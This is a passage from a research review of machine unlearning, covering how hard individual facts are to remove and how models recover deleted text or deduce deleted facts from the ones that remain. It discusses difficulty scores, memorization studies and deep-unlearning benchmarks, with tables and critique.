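The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which the researchers themselves call strong. Assuming that moving the parameters in any direction harms the retained knowledge is close to assuming the conclusion. Large models have so many parameters that some directions may well affect the target and almost nothing else. The bound also gives no reason why removing a fundamental fact should do more harm than removing an obscure one, unless the constants differ between the two facts, and nobody has measured those constants. The contrast with fine-tuning is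 weaker than it looks, too, because a developer could remove a pre-trained fact by returning to a copy saved before the model learned it, though this would lose everything the model learned afterward.

Another weakness of the experiment is that real and fictitious landmarks differ in more than entanglement. The models had probably seen the real ones far more often, and frequency alone can make facts harder to remove. Recency is a less likely explanation, because the fictitious facts were the newest and the recency effect would have made them slower to forget. The researchers also used LoRA for both fine-tuning and unlearning. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and knowledge added this way may be unusually easy to reverse. A fairer comparison would insert fictitious landmarks during pre-training, as often as the real ones appear.

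### Predicting hardness from the model's circuits

Liu asked whether a classifier could tell which requests a model can satisfy. One would ideally do this by inspecting the model before unlearning anything. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* proposes a score for this purpose, Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty (CUD). A circuit is the set of connections between a model's components that most affect a particular answer. The score works as follows:

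1. The researchers run an unlearning procedure and search for two small groups of reference examples. The loss on the easy group ends up high, and the loss on the hard group stays low. They repeat this five times with different random seeds and keep the examples that recur.
2. They go back to the original model and find the circuits for the easy group, for the hard group and for each example they want to score. To estimate how much a connection matters, they multiply the change in the sending component's output when the input is altered by the answer's sensitivity to the receiving component.
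3. They write each circuit as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for every possible connection, and measure how similar the example's list is to the easy list (s_E) and to the hard list (s_H).
4. They combine the two similarities into a score between 0 (easy) and 1 (hard):

CUD = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

An example with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.6 to the hard one would score 0.2/0.6 = 0.33.

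The researchers used these scores to choose new forget sets from TOFU and ran four unlearning methods on them with unchanged settings. Unlearning efficacy is 100 minus a measure of how closely the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, so higher means more forgetting. The averages were:

| Forget set | Unlearning efficacy | Retained knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU's default | 57.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
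| Hard, chosen by CUD | 43.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 |
| Easy, chosen by CUD | 61.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 |

The models forgot less of the hard set and lost more of what they should have kept, so the result doesn't depend on how one weighs forgetting against retention. CUD was much better at finding hard examples than easy ones, with a drop of 14.1 points for the hard set and a gain of only 3.3 for the easy set. Length doesn't explain the scores, since its correlation with them was −0.02.

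Easy examples relied more on connections among the early and middle layers, and hard ones more on connections near the output. One connection from an early layer to a middle one appeared in 47% of easy circuits and 23% of hard ones. A direct connection from a later layer to the output appeared in 36% of hard circuits and 20% of easy ones. The circuits of hard examples were also spread over more of the model, which the researchers interpret as a sign of entanglement. Testing that directly would require measuring how much these circuits overlap with the circuits for retained facts.

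CUD also requires some unlearning before it can predict which examples will be hard to remove. Finding its reference examples took about an hour for a forget set of 20 authors, though scoring a new example then requires no further unlearning. The method finds some examples that resisted unlearning and looks for others that resemble them. This resemblance also predicts difficulty for other unlearning methods. The reference examples came from gradient ascent with retain-set training, but the hard set also reduced the efficacy of NPO by 18.3 points and of SimNPO by 17.6.

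A more serious limitation is that TOFU contains only fictitious facts, all taught in the same short round of fine-tuning. CUD can rank examples within the easy end of Liu's spectrum, but this doesn't show that it could distinguish knowledge that is easy to remove, such as a car accident in Palo Alto, from knowledge that is hard to remove, such as the fact that the sun rises every day. The researchers' other test, which used film recommendations, doesn't show this either.

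### Predicting hardness from small weight changes

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, propose a score that requires no unlearning at all. They took the idea from studies of people with mild brain injuries, who tend to keep long-term memories and lose recent ones. Their Memory Removal Difficulty (MRD) adds small random changes to all the model's parameters and measures how much the probability of a text changes:

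MRD = | average over random changes of Σ (log p − log p′) / log p |

Here p is each token's original probability, p′ is its probability after the random change, and the sum runs over all tokens in the text. Despite the name, a low MRD means the text is hard to unlearn, because the model's knowledge of it is stable.

To check the score, Feng and colleagues took ten examples from TOFU and ten from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and counted the updates needed to unlearn each one. Examples with lower MRD generally needed more updates, and the order of difficulty was much the same across unlearning methods. Unlike CUD's evaluation on TOFU, the WMDP test covers knowledge from pre-training, but it used only ten examples.

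The score also agrees with the evidence on frequency. Among 40 TOFU examples, frequent texts and texts to which the model already assigned high probability had lower MRD, while texts with rare words or complex sentences had higher MRD. The result for complex sentences may partly reflect their length, because the published formula adds up the changes over all tokens without dividing by the number of tokens. If random changes move the log probability of every token from −0.50 to −0.51, a three-token text has an MRD of 0.06 and a six-token text has 0.12, so the six-token text would count as easier to unlearn only because it is longer.

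Unlearning also doesn't change parameters at random. Gradient ascent moves them in the direction that most reduces the probability of the forget set, so a fact that survives random changes could still be easy to remove with a targeted change. The number of updates measures how quickly the model unlearns a fact, so even if it perfectly matched the fact's resistance to random changes, that wouldn't show how much other knowledge the model loses.

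*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* reports a correlation of −0.27 between the two scores on TOFU, after reversing MRD so that a higher number means harder in both. Examples that one score rates as hard therefore tend, if anything, to look slightly easier by the other. One possible reason is that MRD was validated against the number of updates needed, and CUD against how much of the answer survives a fixed amount of unlearning. Nobody has yet tested whether either score predicts the retention loss from removing real, pre-trained facts when the amount of forgetting is held equal.

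## Knowledge the model can generalize or deduce from what remains

Much of what a model knows would survive retraining without the examples that state it. An image classifier can recognize a new photograph of a cat because it was trained on many others, and a language model may be able to deduce a deleted fact from those that remain.

### How much a model depends on one example

The memorization score measures how much a model's success on a training example depends on having trained on it:

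memorization score = P(correct | example in the training data) − P(correct | example left out)

Both probabilities are averages over many training runs. In a hypothetical example, models might classify an unusual cat photograph correctly 99% of the time when they train on it and 20% of the time when it is left out of training, so its score is 0.79. For an ordinary cat photograph, the figures might be 99% and 98%, so its score is 0.01.

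If unlearning is judged against a retrained model, the ordinary photograph needs almost no unlearning, since the retrained model would get it right 98% of the time. This fits Liu's footnote on perfectly typical examples. If the aim is a model that fails on the photograph, the ordinary one is the harder of the two to unlearn. The other ordinary cat photographs in the retain set train the model to give the right answer, so to fail on this one, the model must either get worse at recognizing cats or learn an arbitrary exception.

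Zhao and colleagues tested how memorization affects unlearning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They scored every training image for memorization and built three forget sets of 3,000 images each, using the images with the lowest scores, those with scores nearest 0.5, and those with the highest. They used the tug-of-war (ToW) metric to compare each unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. With most methods, the two models were closest when the forget set held the least memorized images and furthest apart when it held the most memorized.

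The two relabelling methods showed the reverse, and accuracy on the forget sets explains why. Several other methods left the model still classifying the least memorized images correctly, as a retrained model would, but relabelling forced errors on them. A retrained model often misclassifies the most memorized images, so forcing errors on those brought the relabelled model closer to it.

Since different methods suited different images, Zhao and colleagues proposed RUM, which splits a forget set by level of memorization and unlearns each group in turn with a suitable method. They tested it on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 from each of three levels. They applied no unlearning to the least memorized group, trained the model further on the retain set for the middle group, and used SalUn for the most memorized.

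| Procedure on CIFAR-10 | ToW |
|---|---|
| Further training, whole forget set at once | 0.849 |
| Further training, three random groups in turn | 0.712 |
| Further training, three memorization groups in turn | 0.937 |
| Best method for each memorization group (RUM) | 0.965 |

The first row shows the best result for any single method applied to the whole forget set at once. Splitting the set by memorization accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement over that result. The rest comes from changing methods between groups and is within the margin of error. The researchers had also chosen those methods from earlier results on the same dataset. The forget set suited the procedure because it contained equal numbers of examples from each memorization level. Zhao and colleagues note that the vast majority of training examples are barely memorized, so a random deletion request would consist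 mostly of images that need no unlearning by this standard.

### Why another study finds memorized examples easier

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that stronger memorization makes forgetting easier. It analyzes gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set, starting from a fully trained model.

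A simplified version of their argument looks at a single direction in which the parameters can move. Let h_F and h_R be the curvature of the forget-set and retain-set losses in that direction, meaning how sharply each loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Leaving aside the randomness of training on small batches, which the paper's theorems take into account, each step multiplies the distance moved by

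1 + η[αh_F − (1 − α)h_R]

Here η is the step size and α is the weight on forgetting, which Chang and Khanna set to 0.3 in their image experiments. If both sets depend equally on the direction, with curvature h, the multiplier is 1 − 0.4ηh and the distance shrinks, because training on the retain set pulls the model back faster than gradient ascent pushes it away. If only the forget set depends on the direction, the multiplier is 1 + 0.3ηh and the distance grows exponentially. For example, with an invented value of ηh = 0.1, 100 steps shrink the distance to under 2% of its original size in the first case and enlarge it about 19 times in the second. Memorized details resemble the second case because they are specific to individual examples.

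Chang and Khanna trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on images with different amounts of random noise, expecting noisier images to make the models memorize more. They then had the models unlearn a tenth of the training set, called the forget set. After 450 steps, the average loss on the forget set was 2.5 with the least noise, 2.9 with a medium amount and 5.6 with the most. Results varied so much between runs that the difference between the first two means little, but the models trained on the noisiest images clearly forgot faster.

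Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Chang and Khanna measure how fast the loss on the forget set rises, whereas Zhao and colleagues measure the gap from a retrained model. The model's behavior on the odd photograph, which scored 0.79, must change a lot to match the retrained model's, but it may change quickly. Its behavior on the ordinary photograph already almost matches and is hard to change further. Zhao and colleagues' accuracy figures fit this explanation. Several methods barely reduced accuracy on the least memorized images but reduced it substantially on the most memorized, so memorized images were also easier to unlearn in their experiment when measured by the amount forgotten.

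This is still an inference from two different designs. Chang and Khanna compared models trained on noisier and cleaner data, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared images within one dataset. Chang and Khanna's theory also counts any escape from the original parameters as successful unlearning, even if the model has lost everything, and their CIFAR-10 test tracked only the forget set. Measuring both the loss and the damage to retained knowledge for Zhao and colleagues' three groups would test the inference more directly.

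### Text that a retrained model still completes

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can reproduce text after it is removed from the training data. They pre-trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch.

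The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. For every such sequence the researchers looked up, they found near-duplicates that had not been deleted. Many sequences came from web templates, such as a genealogy site that repeats the same sentences for each surname. Deleting exact copies had left most of the content in place, so the 40% reflects the difficulty of specifying a forget set more than any impressive generalization.

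A stricter filter also deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence. This reduced the share of target sequences the model completed to about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But the filter removed about 31% of the training tokens, while deleting only exact copies removed 0.05%.

Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can reconstruct text from damaged copies. They fine-tuned models on many versions of a short passage, each with half of its tokens replaced at random. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original exactly.

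In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B from scratch and replicated the main finding. Their model completed 74.4% of the sequences in the experiment without having seen them verbatim. This confirms that the effect occurs in another model, but the figure isn't comparable with the 40%, because the corpus was different and the training run was about six times as long and included nine other experiments.

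Liu and colleagues therefore warn that unlearning alone may not always stop a model from producing a particular text, such as a harmful one.

### Deducing a fact from other facts

Suppose a model keeps the facts "A is B's wife" and "B is C's father". It can deduce that A is married to C's father and infer that A is probably C's mother, though A might be C's stepmother. Someone who asked a developer to remove the fact that A is C's mother would therefore get little protection if the model kept the other two facts.

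Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give this problem a formal definition. Let K be the set of facts the model knows, R a set of rules for deducing facts from one another, and U the facts that an unlearning method removes. The deductive closure Ω(K \ U, R) contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them by applying the rules as often as necessary. The method has deeply unlearned a target fact k if

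k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Under one of their rules, Y is X's child if Z is both X's husband and Y's father. The rule treats this inference as certain, so it excludes the possibility that X is Y's stepmother.

More than one set of removals can satisfy the definition. If the family example were the whole of K, one could remove the target and the marriage, or the target and the fact about C's father. Both are minimal deep unlearning sets because no smaller part of either would be enough. The benchmark's recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever set gives the highest share. Removing only the target would give a recall of 1/2. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set which the model keeps.

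The benchmark contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, plus 48 rules. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on it and tried to remove 55 facts, one at a time, with four methods. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact itself without much loss, but no method reached both a recall and an accuracy of 0.8. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7B did best, keeping 77% of the other facts when recall was at least 0.8. Most of the damage was to other family relationships, while more than 80% of the biographical facts survived.

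Losing almost a quarter of the other facts to remove one seems like a large loss, but the methods were given only the target fact and did no training on a retain set. They could remove its supporting facts only by damaging whatever the model stored in a similar way. The experiment therefore shows that these methods don't single out the supporting facts when given only the target. It doesn't show how many other facts would be lost if the supporting facts were removed deliberately. The experiment is too lenient in another respect, because a method with a recall of 0.8 may leave one complete way to deduce the target, in which case it hasn't deeply unlearned the fact.

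### Weighing the supporting facts

Real facts seldom follow from one another by strict rules, and models have low confidence in some of them, so *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) takes the model's confidence into account. The researchers chose 200 real facts as targets for each of two models and searched for chains of up to three related facts linking the two parts of each target. They counted a related fact if the model affirmed it with enough confidence. Another language model then rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly the remaining facts supported the target.

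They calculated how far unlearning had reduced this rating, first for the target alone and then with the supporting facts included. The second figure was more than 30% lower than the first in 27 of the 40 combinations of model, method and settings. Some of these percentages exaggerate the problem because the method had hardly worked. In one case the figure fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. In a more successful run, NPO's figure on Llama-3-8B fell from 0.690 to 0.585.

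The inferences also vary in strength. In one example, a model had apparently forgotten that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still affirmed that the firm is known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The deleted fact is therefore a good guess but not a certainty, since an owner can hire different architects for different buildings. When three doctoral students rated 50 such cases, their scores correlated strongly with the language model's.

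In that study the outside model does the reasoning, whereas *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tested the unlearned model itself with questions that required two or three steps. After unlearning facts with NPO through direct questions, Llama-3-8B scored 0.635 for forgetting on direct questions but only 0.406 on multi-step ones, though the multi-step score had been slightly the higher of the two before unlearning.

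In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) deliberately remove supporting facts. They call each chain of facts that supports the target a path, and give it the confidence of its weakest fact. They then look for a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total confidence that includes at least one fact from every path. In an invented example, one path has facts with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and another has 0.8 and 0.7. The path confidences are therefore 0.6 and 0.7, and the minimum cut removes the weaker fact from each path, for a total confidence of 1.3. If both paths also ran through a shared fact with a confidence of 0.95, the minimum cut would remove only that fact, because 0.95 is less than 1.3.

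The researchers tested this on facts about the Harry Potter novels in two recent models. The table shows the results for NPO with retain-set training. The forgetting score measures how far the supporting paths have weakened, and a score of 1 means that all of them are broken. "Nearby answers" is the share of answers about neighboring facts that stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: forgetting | Nearby answers | Gemma4-31B: forgetting | Nearby answers |
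|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |

On Qwen, the cut achieved most of the forgetting with much less damage. On Gemma, it left many paths usable, and removing everything ruined the model's knowledge of the surrounding facts. Part of the shortfall may come from the search, which found paths for 96 of the 100 targets on Qwen and 93 on Gemma.

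### Measuring Liu's unlearning scope

Supporting paths can help measure what Liu called the unlearning scope, the range of knowledge that must be removed along with a fact. Wang and colleagues chose the 100 targets with the most paths in their reference collection of facts, and these had about 32 paths each on Qwen and 28 on Gemma. The number of paths is the number of ways to recover a fact, but Liu's scope is closer to the size of the smallest cut, the smallest set of facts whose removal breaks every path. If fifty paths all rely on the same marriage, removing that one fact breaks them all, but if they have no facts in common, fifty facts must be removed.

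Liu's guess that the scope grows exponentially also becomes testable. A supporting fact may itself be deducible from others, so removing it means blocking those deductions too. If every removed fact could be deduced in two independent ways, and blocking each required removing one more fact, the number of facts to remove would double at every level: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The growth would slow once the same facts began to recur. Wu and colleagues' definition covers these further levels, and in their invented families a single target could require removing more than ten facts. Nobody has yet measured how this number differs between obscure and fundamental facts.

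It is also unclear whether facts with more paths are harder to unlearn. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of targets from 50 to 200, adding facts with fewer paths, average forgetting fell from 0.991 to 0.729. This doesn't show that fewer paths make unlearning harder, because the forget set also grew and the search may have missed more of the added facts' paths. A proper test would compare facts that have few paths with facts that have many, while keeping their frequency and the size of the forget set the same.

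Path counts will probably work worst for the most fundamental knowledge. They suit facts about named people and places, which link together in definite ways. Dahal and colleagues restrict their main multi-step tests to such facts because common-sense relations often have several valid answers, which makes chains of them unreliable. A model's knowledge that the sun rises every day comes from a great many passages, few of which would appear as a link in any chain.
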